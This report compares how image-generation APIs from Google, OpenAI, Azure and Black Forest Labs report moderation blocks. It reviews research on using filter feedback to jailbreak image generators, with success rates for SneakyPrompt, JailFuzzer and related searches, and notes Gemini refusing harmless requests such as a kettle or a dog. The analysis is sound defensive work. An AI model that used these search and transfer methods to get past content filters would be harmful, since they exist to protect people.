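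Checking for a picture avoids that mistake but doesn't show why the picture is missing. According to Google's *Gemini image generation limitations*, an ambiguous prompt can also produce text alone, and the model sometimes stops before finishing. The shop would have to read the text to tell a refusal from a misunderstanding. Another finish reason, NO_IMAGE, means the model should have generated an image but didn't. Google doesn't explain when a reply gets NO_IMAGE instead of STOP.

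The text of a refusal can be unhelpful. Caio_P, whose request for a kettle failed because of the boiling water, also asked for a dog. The stated reason for refusing was that the picture might promote advice about animal health. When Caio_P asked for a generic, non-identifiable dog, the stated objection was that the picture could reveal personal information about the owner. In the one full response that Caio_P posted, the finish reason was "stop" and a field named "refusal" was empty, so software relying on either field would have missed the refusal. Another developer reported similar refusals, including one for a boat on a lake, after calling Gemini's standard functions, so Caio_P's choice of function is probably not the whole explanation.

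Explanations like these would mislead someone probing the filter as much as an honest developer, and a stock refusal gives either of them almost no information. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh turned off every adjustable filter and still received "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that," sometimes after the model had agreed to draw the picture. TKR_Josh suspected a safeguard inside the model that ignores the settings. That could explain why the model agreed and then refused, but a model can also change course partway through an answer without such a safeguard. One of the requests was for a cartoon character firing a gun, so this may not have been a false block.

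### Block reasons for prompts

When a filter blocks the prompt, Gemini returns a promptFeedback section instead of an answer. This section has a block reason and a field for a readable message. The reference defines eight values for the block reason.

| Block reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SAFETY | A filter blocked the prompt for safety reasons |
| IMAGE_SAFETY | The prompt contains content that is unsafe for image generation |
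| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | The prompt contains prohibited content |
| BLOCKLIST | The prompt contains a term from a blocklist |
| JAILBREAK | The prompt is an attempt to get around the safeguards |
| MODEL_ARMOR | Model Armor, a separate Google screening service, blocked the prompt |
| OTHER | Another reason, such as the prompt's language or other harmful content |
| BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason specified |

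None of these values identifies a subject such as violence or celebrities. If the shop's sword prompt failed with IMAGE_SAFETY, the shop would know that the problem arose before generation, but not that the weapon had triggered the filter. OTHER is even harder to interpret, because an unsupported language and a harmful request can both trigger it.

Even the stage at which IMAGE_SAFETY applies is slightly uncertain. pub.dev's *imageSafety constant*, which documents a programming package for Gemini, describes this block reason as applying to "candidates", Gemini's term for generated answers, not prompts.

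### Finish reasons for pictures

Each candidate has its own finish reason. Besides STOP, the reference lists 16 values, five of them specific to images.

| Finish reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IMAGE_SAFETY | The finished picture may break Google's safety policies |
| IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT | The finished picture may show something prohibited |
| IMAGE_RECITATION | The finished picture may copy an existing source |
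| IMAGE_OTHER | Work on the picture ended for a reason that no other value covers |
| NO_IMAGE | The model should have generated an image but didn't |
| SAFETY | The content may break Google's safety policies |
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | The content may be prohibited |
| RECITATION | The content may reproduce an existing source |
| SPII | The content may include sensitive personal information |
| BLOCKLIST | The content includes a term from a blocklist |
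| MODEL_ARMOR | Model Armor blocked the response |
| MAX_TOKENS | The answer reached its maximum length |
| MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL | The model made an unreadable request to outside software |
| UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL | The model made an invalid request to outside software, such as one the developer had not enabled |
| OTHER | The model stopped for a reason not otherwise specified |
| FINISH_REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason specified |

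Some developers may not receive every value in this list. In the study of copyright and trademark filters described earlier, Nano Banana returned only an "unknown" error, although IMAGE_RECITATION looks like the obvious label for a copyright block.

Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, as it stood in October 2026, also defines two values differently from the table. It applies IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT to an image in the prompt, and NO_IMAGE to a prompt that should have included an image. Because of this conflict, if a visitor uploaded a photograph for a postcard, the shop would not know whether to ask for another photograph or retry the same one. The table's definitions are more likely to be right for image generation, because Google's safety page for the Gemini image models also lists IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT as a reason for blocking a response.

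Google's interfaces report blocked requests differently. The established one returns status 200, the web code for success, according to a reply in the forum thread *FinishReason*, so the developer's software has to look inside the response for the reason. The newer Interactions API, which Google offers for at least one Gemini image model, returns a 400 error with a code and a message, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

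This makes a block harder to overlook, but the code "safety" can refer to either the input or the response. The Interactions API has a separate code, image_safety, for blocked image generation. Google advises developers to change the input and retry after any of these codes, although an identical retry can succeed if the output was blocked.

### Ratings that may not arrive

Gemini can attach safety ratings to a prompt or an answer. Each rating has a harm category, a probability from NEGLIGIBLE to HIGH, and a field that shows whether it caused a block. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, ratings on Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex AI, can also include a severity level and numeric scores for probability and severity.

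Unlike Imagen's scores, these ratings can accompany blocked content. In a sample from Google, a blocked answer has a probability score of about 0.954 for dangerous content and a severity score of about 0.434. The sample gives eight decimal places, although the text above it describes the scores as rounded to one. The sample comes from a guide to Gemini's text models, so it doesn't show that blocked images come with similar scores.

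The evidence that safety ratings accompany images is mixed. Google lists several Nano Banana models among those that support safety settings, and describes ratings as part of every evaluated prompt or answer. The technical reference also has a rating field specifically for Gemini 2.0 image output. If Google detects minors in an image, it overrides any looser threshold the developer set, and this field records the override. Google therefore at least designed ratings to accompany Gemini 2.0 images.

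A response can arrive with no picture, message or ratings. chao_ren posted one in *Gemini-3-pro-image-preview response finishReason other*, with the finish reason OTHER. The reported total was 1,156 tokens (units of text or image data), with 979 for the prompt and 177 for the model's reasoning, leaving none for output. The model may have stopped before it drew anything, or Google may not count blocked output.

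Ratings may be missing because the adjustable filters are set to OFF by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which also turns off ratings. BLOCK_NONE disables automatic blocking but keeps the ratings, so that developers can apply their own rules. Google restricts access to BLOCK_NONE for the text models on Agent Platform.

BLOCK_NONE would also help someone probing the filter, since it gives feedback on content that the adjustable filters would otherwise block. Four probability levels in four categories can carry at most 8 bits, far less than the 41.5 bits of Imagen's 12 prompt scores, but Gemini's numeric scores would add detail. Neither the levels nor the numeric scores would show how close a request is to triggering the blocks that stay on regardless of settings.

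### Blocks that no setting lifts

Developers can set thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The strictest threshold blocks content with a low or higher probability of harm, and the loosest active one blocks only content with a high probability. On some routes the filter can also consider severity.

Other protections are always on, and Google says they cover harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. For the text models, Google classes PROHIBITED_CONTENT and SPII as blocks from filters that developers can't adjust, and SAFETY as a block from a filter they can adjust.

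The Gemini documents classify IMAGE_SAFETY and IMAGE_OTHER inconsistently, so a developer who receives either can't tell whether a looser threshold would help. It is also unclear whether developers can still set separate thresholds for images. One forum post includes settings for four image categories, such as HARM_CATEGORY_IMAGE_HATE, but TKR_Josh wrote that the image settings had disappeared from Vertex AI. Google's October list has only the four general categories.

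The model can still decline requests when the filters are off. Google describes its text filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour, and TKR_Josh's experience suggests the same is true of the image models' filters.

### Three pictures and a vague reason

Developers' complaints show how useful Gemini's stated reason for a block is to them, but they can't show how often Gemini blocks harmless pictures, because people rarely post about requests that worked.

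In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, Katje describes an app for redrawing fictional characters that Katje had built. With every threshold set to none, Katje uploaded a picture of a woman in a T-shirt and short jeans and asked for the same character laughing. Gemini returned IMAGE_OTHER. Katje then used the app's button for having an AI model analyse errors. The model suggested that the character shared her name with a public figure and that her pose resembled distress. Katje acted on one of the suggestions without success.

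After a similar failure, the analysis added copyright, suggestive anatomy and distorted faces to the list of possible causes. According to the analysis, Gemini had generated a picture and then blocked it, but IMAGE_OTHER doesn't establish that. The app had accepted most of the other pictures Katje tried, and two of Katje's other apps accepted this one, so the cause may have been some combination of the picture and the app's instructions. An Imagen-style code for celebrities or sexual content would have ruled out most of these guesses.

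In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a developer reports that the API blocked a magazine cover dozens of times with IMAGE_SAFETY, a more specific label that did not help. The developer considered the cover entirely harmless, and the Gemini app and two of Google's testing tools accepted it. The API returned a rating only once, and it was "low". All three threshold settings the developer tried should have allowed a low rating, so the block probably came from a filter that the rating didn't cover, or from a fault.

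*Gemini Image API PROHIBITED CONTENT While working in chat* is a post by a developer who wanted an advertisement showing a person in their early thirties on a train, wearing a breathing belt over a T-shirt. The chat version of Gemini generated the picture every time, but many of the API requests failed with PROHIBITED_CONTENT. Google explains in its guide to the text models that this value usually refers to child sexual abuse material. If the museum shop automatically closed the account of anyone who triggered it, the shop could treat an innocent customer as a suspect in a serious crime. The post also doesn't show whether the value was a block reason or a finish reason, so it is unclear whether a filter blocked the prompt or the generated image.

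### Moving from Imagen to Gemini

Gemini's responses may still include Imagen's support codes. In April 2026 Google's safety page for the Gemini image models still listed the codes, with a sample response showing the violence code 56562880 in the raiFilteredReason field. But as of August, the technical reference for Gemini's responses still had no such field. A code could also appear in the free-text message that may accompany a block. None of the Gemini errors quoted in these forum threads includes one, so developers should log the messages but not rely on finding a code there.

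| Feedback | Imagen | Gemini image models |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation stage | In the code table, with some ambiguities | Separate fields for prompt and response, with conflicting definitions |
| Category of a block | Usually available from a support code | Available only if a rating or message gives it |
| Scores for blocked content | None | Documented for text; unconfirmed for images |
| Explanation | Standard error message | Sometimes the model's own words |

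Gemini's finish reasons omit the most useful detail in Imagen's support codes, the category of filter that blocked the request. When mkcoder asked Imagen for a portrait of John Smith, the support code pointed to the celebrity filter, which suggested that the name was the problem. Gemini could block the same request with IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_OTHER, and mkcoder, or anyone probing the filters, would have to guess whether the name, the face or something else was responsible.

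## OpenAI, Azure and Black Forest Labs: naming the stage and the category

Gemini's finish reasons rarely show what kind of content caused a block. An error from OpenAI's image API may include a broad category, such as violence, along with the moderation stage. Black Forest Labs, which sells its own image generators, reports only the stage. Microsoft sells OpenAI's image models through its cloud platform, Azure, where limited evidence suggests that developers have to work out the stage from the wording of the error message.

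### From an empty error to moderation_blocked

OpenAI's older errors were much less informative. In *DALL-E API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted a DALL-E error with empty message and code fields. The only clue was the type, image_generation_user_error, which OpenAI uses for failures the user may be able to correct. The developer was probably right to blame moderation, but the error didn't confirm it.

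OpenAI released gpt-image-1 in April 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Blocked requests returned the code `moderation_blocked` and a message that the request might contain content the safety system doesn't allow. In *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, a developer reported getting this error for a Star Wars meme that DALL-E 3 had generated. The code showed that a filter had blocked the request, but not why. The cause could have been copyright, or the filter could have misinterpreted Yoda's line "Size matters not".

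A fuller error appears in *API Issue*, a forum thread about gpt-image-2, which OpenAI released on April 21, 2026.

| Field | DALL-E | gpt-image-1 | gpt-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Empty | moderation_blocked | moderation_blocked |
| Message | Empty | General rejection | Rejection with a request ID and the violation "sexual" |
| Moderation stage | None | None | "output" |
| Categories | None | None | "sexual" |

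The stage and categories are in an object called moderation_details. OpenAI documents this object in its developer guide to image generation, so the evidence for it no longer depends on errors posted in forums. It is unclear when the object first appeared, because the changelog has no entry for it up to November 5, 2026. The forum errors suggest that OpenAI added it some time after releasing gpt-image-1, perhaps with gpt-image-2 or an intermediate model such as gpt-image-1.5 in December 2025. This inference is a little uncertain because developers sometimes shorten an error before they post it.

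### What moderation_details contains

OpenAI describes the object as "coarse debugging context without exposing internal classifier labels or scores". The omission is therefore deliberate, although OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint does return scores. The guide doesn't give a reason. An obvious one is to make probing harder, but OpenAI may also want to be able to change its classifiers without breaking developers' software.

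The stage can be "input", "output" or "unknown". OpenAI calls "unknown" a rare fallback for blocks whose origin is hard to determine. "Input" covers both the prompt and any uploaded pictures. If a visitor to the museum shop uploaded a photograph of a sword and asked for a velvet cushion underneath, an input block wouldn't show whether the photograph or the instruction triggered it. The finish reason that AWS documents for Stable Image Ultra distinguishes between the prompt and the input image.

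The categories come as a list, so one block can have several. OpenAI gives harassment, self-harm, sexual and violence as examples, not as a complete set. The VisualErase researchers, whose service was based on OpenAI's, received a category for public figures, and a developer in the gpt-image-2 thread refers to an input refusal labelled "other". Software that recognises only the four examples would therefore miss some blocks. The object is also optional, so a developer may still receive moderation_blocked with no details, as happened in 2025.

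OpenAI supplies sample code that turns the details into a hint for the user. In its example, the user requests a poster humiliating a coworker, and the hint suggests removing abusive language and focusing on neutral visual details. The code checks for harassment first and otherwise bases the hint on the stage. A request for a sword blocked for violence would therefore get only the general hint for its stage, and the museum shop would have to write a better one itself.

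The developer in the gpt-image-2 thread asked for six pictures and received a single error, with one stage and one category. The error doesn't show whether all six pictures triggered the filter or one caused the whole batch to be rejected. The developer also reported that other requests returned fewer pictures than requested, with no field explaining why. In those cases, the missing pictures would be the only feedback, which is less informative than the code that some Imagen versions returned for each blocked picture.

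OpenAI's moderation parameter lets developers choose between two filter settings. The default, "auto", limits some kinds of content that may be unsuitable for certain ages, and "low" is less restrictive. The blocked request for six pictures already used "low", so the developer had no looser setting to try. The error also doesn't indicate how close the request came to being allowed.

### Where OpenAI's blocks arise

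In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes three stages at which it can stop a request. First, safety classifiers check the request before it reaches the image generator, and OpenAI refuses any request they flag as breaking its policy, which it calls an upstream refusal. Second, within the image system, a model trained to reason about content policies checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and can block generation. Third, the same model checks the finished picture and can withhold it from the user.

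The last two stages match "input" and "output" in the API's errors. An upstream refusal might also appear as "input", or it might reach the user as a sentence from the language model with no error code. These matches are inferences, because OpenAI's card describes ChatGPT and doesn't mention the API, and the two can behave differently. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL-E 3 refused far more harmless prompts through ChatGPT than through the API.

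The later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is probably a better guide to the API, because OpenAI tested Sunburst and Flare, two models that developers can call by name. It describes the same three stages but adds a check that examines the prompt and uploaded images together to catch malicious edits. Such a check can block a photograph and an instruction that would each be harmless alone. But even in this card, OpenAI's only explicit statement about the API concerns watermarks.

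OpenAI released its newest image models, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. The developer guide gives one set of instructions for handling blocked requests to the 2.5 and 2.6 models, so both should use the same error format.

The museum shop has reason to be cautious about treating an output block as a sign of innocence, even though the prompt passed. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check alone caught about 20% of the violations that the prompt and image checks caught in standard mode, and about 45% (184 of 406) in thinking mode (both shares calculated from OpenAI's results). If the prompt check had run first, those 184 would have been output blocks, and all of them came from prompts that OpenAI had designed to produce forbidden pictures.

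OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between the modes. Thinking mode turns many risky requests into safe ones, so perhaps the remaining violations tend to start from prompts that look harmless. The stage shows a developer where OpenAI stopped a request, but not whether the user meant well.

The categories in the system cards are also more specific than the example labels in the developer guide. The card for Images 2.5 reports results for extremism, political content and wrongdoing, among others, but OpenAI doesn't say which public label a block in each category would carry. OpenAI also applies a biological-risk policy to every input and output, after an expert found that a few pictures from Images 2.0 could have helped a novice with harmful tasks. A biology teacher whose diagram was blocked under this policy would have good reason to want a label for it, but none of the four documented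 examples fits.

### Azure's two messages

The evidence on the error format of Azure's image service comes from *Request for Assistance* (Chennakesavulu, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support site about failed attempts to edit pictures with two OpenAI models. The request to gpt-image-1.5 returned a 404 error, which usually means a wrong address or an unavailable feature. The request to gpt-image-1 failed with the message "Your request was rejected by the safety system".

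Q&A Assist, an AI tool that answers questions on the site, described Azure's format for such blocks. According to the tool, Azure returns the code contentFilter with one of two messages:

- "Your task failed as a result of our safety system."
- "Generated image was filtered as a result of our safety system."

The message about a generated image clearly refers to an output block. The other message presumably covers rejected prompts and uploaded pictures, although this isn't explicit in the tool. If so, the input and output stages share one code, and software can tell them apart only by comparing the message text, which could fail whenever Microsoft rewords a message.

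There are reasons to doubt the tool's account. According to the tool, Azure did not offer editing through the API for gpt-image-1.5. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure's documentation lists editing among the abilities of its GPT image models, and suspected that the address or API version was wrong. The message Chennakesavulu received also matches the opening of the gpt-image-2 error from OpenAI's own API, rather than either of the tool's two messages, so Azure may pass on OpenAI's errors for some models. Software that recognises both contentFilter and moderation_blocked would be safest until a developer has seen a real block.

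None of the messages in the thread includes a category or a severity level. This is only weak evidence that Azure doesn't return them for images, because Chennakesavulu quoted one sentence and the full response may have contained more. A developer on Azure should log the whole response before concluding that it gives no reason.

The moderator couldn't tell whether the uploaded picture or the instruction had caused the block, and suggested making the instruction more neutral and trying another picture. This is sensible advice, but changing one input at a time and resending the request is also a small-scale form of probing. Withholding the reason for a block can therefore lead honest developers to do what looks like an attacker's work. A field identifying which input caused the block would have made at least one of those requests unnecessary.

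### Black Forest Labs' two statuses

Black Forest Labs doesn't return the picture in its first reply. The developer submits a request and then asks for the result, using a task ID, until the picture is ready or something has gone wrong. Black Forest Labs reports blocks through the status of the task:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Request Moderated | The filter flagged the prompt or an uploaded picture before processing |
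| Content Moderated | The filter flagged the finished picture |

Faults have a separate status, "Error", so a developer doesn't have to guess whether a filter was involved, as the researchers who tested Nano Banana had to. But the sample responses for both kinds of block give no category, only the task ID, the status and an empty result.

The Black Forest Labs response format has room for a moderation reason. The company's technical description of the API includes an optional object called "details", which can hold any kind of information. The object is empty in the sample response in *Get Result*, and neither description mentions moderation reasons. The shop should log the object in case it ever contains something useful, but shouldn't build features that depend on it.

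Developers can adjust the filter with the safety_tolerance parameter. The default is 2 and the strictest setting is 0. The loosest is 6 in the API documentation but 5 in the help page that Black Forest Labs updated in June 2026. The help page suggests raising the tolerance when the filter blocks content appropriate for the developer's use. The shop could do that for swords, but raising the tolerance for every request would also loosen the filter for any visitor who wanted something worse.

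Developers can learn more from an adjustable filter than its statuses alone show by resending a prompt at different settings. If a prompt fails at a tolerance of 2 but passes at 3, the developer learns roughly how close it was to the default limit. If the settings are thresholds on a single scale, a few repeated requests could turn label-only feedback on prompts into something like a score with six or seven levels. This is much cruder than a numeric score, and the method is unreliable for finished pictures because the second picture may differ from the first.

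Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for either kind of block. This is fair to customers whose harmless requests are blocked, but it also means that someone probing the filter pays only for the requests that succeed.

### One postcard, three output blocks

Suppose the museum shop sends its request for a medieval sword on a velvet cushion to all three services. Each service accepts the prompt, generates a picture and then blocks it because its filter misclassifies the sword as violent content.

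| | OpenAI | Azure | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a block | Code moderation_blocked | Code contentFilter, according to an AI-generated answer | Status "Content Moderated" |
| Stage | "output", in its own field | Apparent from the message | Apparent from the status |
| Category | "violence", if the optional details arrive | None in the known messages | None documented |
| Score or severity | None | None in the known messages | None documented |

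With OpenAI, the shop would know that the filter had flagged the finished picture for violence. It couldn't see the picture, so it wouldn't know whether the generator had added blood or the filter had wrongly flagged a clean blade. With the other two services, it would know only that the filter had flagged something in the picture. The sword would be the obvious explanation, but the generator might also have added something else, such as a person holding the sword, and the filter might have flagged that instead.

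Since each picture is different, the shop could try the same prompt again, but this becomes less worthwhile with each block. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of harmless prompts produce a blocked picture 5% of the time, and the other 10% produce one 95% of the time. After one block, an identical request has about a 34% chance of success. After two, the chance falls to about 7%, because the prompt is almost certainly among the 10% that are usually blocked.

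Repeating the request once would therefore be reasonable with Black Forest Labs, which wouldn't charge for another block. OpenAI advises against automatically repeating a blocked request without changing the prompt or the uploaded pictures, and its sample hint for an output block recommends changing the prompt, so the shop should invite the visitor to describe the postcard more fully. Repeatedly resending the same request could also make an innocent visitor look like someone probing the filter, particularly if the shop attaches an identifier for each visitor, as OpenAI recommends. The Azure moderator likewise advised revising the request.

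If the revised request also fails, the shop can report a mistaken block. OpenAI and Black Forest Labs both invite such reports and ask for the request ID, so the shop needs to have saved it. In the Azure thread, the moderator asked Chennakesavulu for the exact address and API version of the failed request. Those details would help explain the 404 error but not the block.

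## Experiments on what scores, labels and reasons are worth to a search

In 2018, before today's image APIs existed, researchers were measuring how much feedback from image classifiers helps an attacker. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog", often with a confidence score. An attacker can sometimes make it return the wrong label by altering the picture so slightly that a person barely notices. Finding such an alteration takes many queries, and the number depends heavily on what the classifier returns.

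### Full scores, one score or a label

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one classifier under three levels of feedback. For each test picture, they chose a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier return it.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
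| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The success rates are within ten percentage points of each other, although the label-only rate is less precise because it comes from 100 pictures instead of 1,000. However, the median attack with labels alone took about 234 times as many queries as the median attack with every score. Withholding the scores therefore made the attack harder but didn't prevent it, at least for an attacker who could send that many queries.

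Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial detector of sexual images that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with access to every score and about $6,500 with access to labels alone (calculated from their query counts).

The label-only attack worked by estimating the missing score. The researchers sent 50 slightly different copies of a picture and checked how often the classifier still returned the label they wanted. If most copies kept the label, the picture was probably far from the point where the label would change. The label-only search needed about 54 times as many queries as the search with the top score, which is close to the 50 queries needed for each estimate. An attacker could similarly estimate a score by resending a prompt to Black Forest Labs at different tolerance settings.

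Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its labels. They got it to label a picture of skiers as a dog, with a score of 91%, so the attack could work outside the laboratory. However, they report only this one example and give no query count.

Label-only attacks later improved but remained far less successful than attacks that used full scores. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, reports that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with a limit of 10,000 queries. Attacks that used full scores succeeded almost every time within the same limit.

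But more feedback didn't always produce a better attack. When Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack to use the top label's score, the adapted version mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored the score. They had found only one earlier attack designed for this kind of feedback, so probably nobody had yet worked out how to use the score well. Experiments like these measure what a particular method gains from feedback, and a better method might gain much more.

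### Why a number saves requests

Suppose the museum shop's description of its sword scores 0.84 for violence, above the threshold of 0.70, and the shop is considering ten small wording changes. Five would each lower the score by 0.03 and five would each raise it by 0.03, but the shop doesn't know which are which.

With scores, the shop can try each of the ten changes separately, keep the five that help, and send a final version that scores 0.69, using 11 requests in total. With labels only, each change comes back as "blocked", and so does every combination except the one with exactly the five helpful changes. There are 1,023 possible combinations, so a shop that tried them in random order would need 512 requests on average.

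The effects of real wording changes don't add up this neatly, but a score can still move with every change, whereas a label changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

Rounding the scores to one decimal place, as Imagen did for allowed content, wouldn't have stopped the shop from identifying and discarding the five bad changes in this example. The original 0.84 and an improved 0.81 would both appear as 0.8, but a worsened 0.87 would appear as 0.9.

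### Why prompts are different

The query counts for image classifiers don't apply to prompts. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and expect the score to change slightly, but can't expect the same when changing a word. Replacing "sword" with "blade" may hardly affect a filter's score, while replacing it with "letter opener" may change both the score and the subject of the postcard.

An attack on a classifier also succeeds as soon as the label changes, whereas an attack on an image generator must get a prompt past the filter and still produce the forbidden subject. The prompt filter's score measures only the first. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that several existing attacks often got prompts past the filter but rarely produced a forbidden picture, because the new wording had lost the subject. An output filter adds another obstacle, and random variation between pictures makes its decisions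 harder to learn from.

People and language models know what words mean, so they can make much better guesses about wording than an algorithm can make about pixels. Some prompt searches need only about ten attempts per success rather than thousands. A score could help less in such a short search because there are fewer wasted requests to avoid.

### Three assumptions about the filter's answer

Studies of prompt filters assume different kinds of feedback, but they also differ in their targets and in what they count as success. Their headline results therefore can't be used to rank scores, labels and reasons.

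SneakyPrompt (2023) is an automated search that relies on the service's block decision and the finished picture. According to *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), the block decision did not show which filter had blocked a prompt.

In *BSPA*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a tool to write prompts, using scores from filters they ran or called themselves rather than from the commercial generators they later tested. On Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, 19.3% of the tool's prompts produced a forbidden picture, compared with 7.7% for a language model without this training. A selection of the prompts succeeded 18.1% of the time on DALL-E 3. The main results don't include query counts.

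Hiding the image API's scores would not have prevented this training, because commercial filters that return scores are available separately, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. When Tian and colleagues switched to online filter services for the scores, the success rate rose slightly, to 21.1%, and they concluded that the choice of filter had little influence.

In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) assumed that the prompt filter might also give a reason in words. Their main target was ShieldLM, a language model that evaluates the meaning of a prompt. Of 200 test prompts, mostly sexual, 99.0% eventually got past it, averaging 8.5 attempts per success. A separate output filter then allowed 59.0% of the pictures, or 75.5% when the researchers added a technique aimed at that filter.

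None of the image APIs described so far documents an explanation written by the filter itself. Gemini's refusals come closest, but the example of the kettle that might scald someone shows that they can reveal little about the real cause. Chen and colleagues argue that written reasons will become more common as providers adopt language models as filters, but adopting one doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI already uses such a model in ChatGPT's image system, yet its API documentation lists only a stage and broad categories.

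### The same filters, different attacks

Chen and colleagues also ran several earlier attacks against the same filters, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives the share of prompts that got past three language models used as prompt filters. PGJ, DACA and JailFuzzer are attacks by other researchers.

| Attack | Feedback from the filter | ShieldLM | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
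| PGJ | None | 20.5% | 45.5% | 62.5% |
| DACA | None | 79.2% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| SneakyPrompt | Block decision | 8.9% | 10.5% | 35.5% |
| JailFuzzer | Block decision | 73.5% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | Block decision and reason | 99.0% | 83.5% | 97.0% |

The success rates do not rise steadily down the table, as they would if feedback were the main influence. SneakyPrompt did worse than both attacks that had no contact with the filter. JailFuzzer received the same kind of feedback as SneakyPrompt but got about eight times as many prompts past ShieldLM. Against DeepSeek-V3, JailFuzzer came within half a point of the attack that could use reasons.

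DACA's strong results call for some caution because they appear to rest on only 24 prompts, and its pictures matched the intended subjects less well than those of the other attacks in the table. The researchers who built the last attack also ran all the others, and people usually get the best results from their own method. Even so, the large gap between SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer suggests that the method matters at least as much as the feedback.

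An attack's success also depends on the type of filter. SneakyPrompt got 97.0% of its prompts past a simple list of forbidden words. A strict classifier held Chen and colleagues' attack to a 31.0% success rate, but it also flagged 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions. A provider with a filter like that could worry less about what its error messages reveal, but it would probably lose the museum shop as a customer.

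### Removing the score or the reason

To measure how much a block reason helps a search, researchers need to run the same search with and without it, changing nothing else. This is called an ablation.

Chen and colleagues began with a simple version of their attack and added parts one at a time. When the language model that rewrote the prompts received no feedback from the filter, 47.0% of the prompts got past ShieldLM, with an average of 22.4 attempts per success. With feedback, 91.5% got past it, and the average fell to 14.5 attempts.

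This is good evidence that a prompt search can gain a lot from a filter's answer. But the researchers gave the search the block decision and the reason together, so the decision alone might have produced most of the improvement or hardly any of it. They say their attack falls back on generic rewriting when a filter gives only a yes or no, which suggests that the reason was useful, but they don't report how much worse that version performs.

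In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to write prompts and another to judge each prompt and picture. The judge returned scores and written reasons to the prompt-writing model, and the researchers tested removing each separately. The target was a version of Stable Diffusion with extra safety training, and the test covered only sexual content. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed OpenAI's moderation tool and an automated grader classified a resulting picture as unsafe.

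| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.7% |
| Without written reasons | 30.5% |
| Without score guidance | 21.8% |
| Without either | 27.3% |

Removing the reasons lowered the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, and removing the score guidance lowered it by 15.8. The attack did better with neither kind of feedback (last row) than with reasons alone, so in this setup the reasons helped only in combination with the scores. This makes it hard to conclude from the two drops that a score is about twice as useful as a reason.

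"Score guidance" also included a list of the most successful earlier prompts, which may have been more useful than the score itself. Another component of the attack used the judge's scores to influence word choice and apparently stayed on in all four versions. If so, even the version "without either" still benefited from scores.

Some of the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 600 prompts per version, developed from 30 starting points. The gap between 30.5% and 27.3% is then 19 prompts, which could easily be chance.

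The grader is another source of doubt, because Google's Gemma both graded the results and acted as the judge during the search. A different automated grader ranked the four versions in the same order, but human graders counted fewer successes. In the main experiment, which covered more categories, Gemma rated 32.5% of attempts on this generator as successes. When three people assessed a sample, a majority agreed on success in 15.0% of cases, and all three agreed in 2.5%.

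The scores and reasons in these prompt studies came from the attacker's own judge, so a provider couldn't have withheld them. For an image API, this is the most important limitation. None of the studies removes a provider's score or reason while keeping the block decision and everything else the same, so none measures what that score or reason adds. They also don't test a category by itself, which is mostly what Imagen's support codes and OpenAI's moderation details supply.

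*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, but it studies verifiers, which try to work out from an image's pixels where the image came from, rather than safety filters. The experiment kept the test images, the attack budget and the verifiers fixed and varied only what the attacker could see. Attacks still worked when the verifier answered only yes or no. The defender did clearly better only when the verifier could also decline to answer in borderline cases.

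That option is of limited use to an image API, which must either deliver the picture or withhold it. A declined request would look much like a block to both the museum shop and an attacker.

### Practising somewhere else

An attacker may not need any answers from the target service, because they can search on a different filter and then try the finished prompts on the target. Chen and colleagues tested this with the three language-model filters. The table compares searching on the target with searching on each of the other two.

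| Target | Success after searching on the target | Success after searching elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 99.0% | 94.0% (from DeepSeek-V3), 92.5% (from GPT-4.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 97.0% (from ShieldLM), 95.0% (from DeepSeek-V3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5% | 83.5% (from ShieldLM), 80.0% (from GPT-4.1) |

Searching directly on the target raised the success rate by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain may be even smaller for DeepSeek-V3, because the comparison with earlier attacks gives 83.5% for a direct search, the same as for prompts that came from ShieldLM. Adding filter feedback to the search nearly doubled the success rate, but the choice of filter mattered much less.

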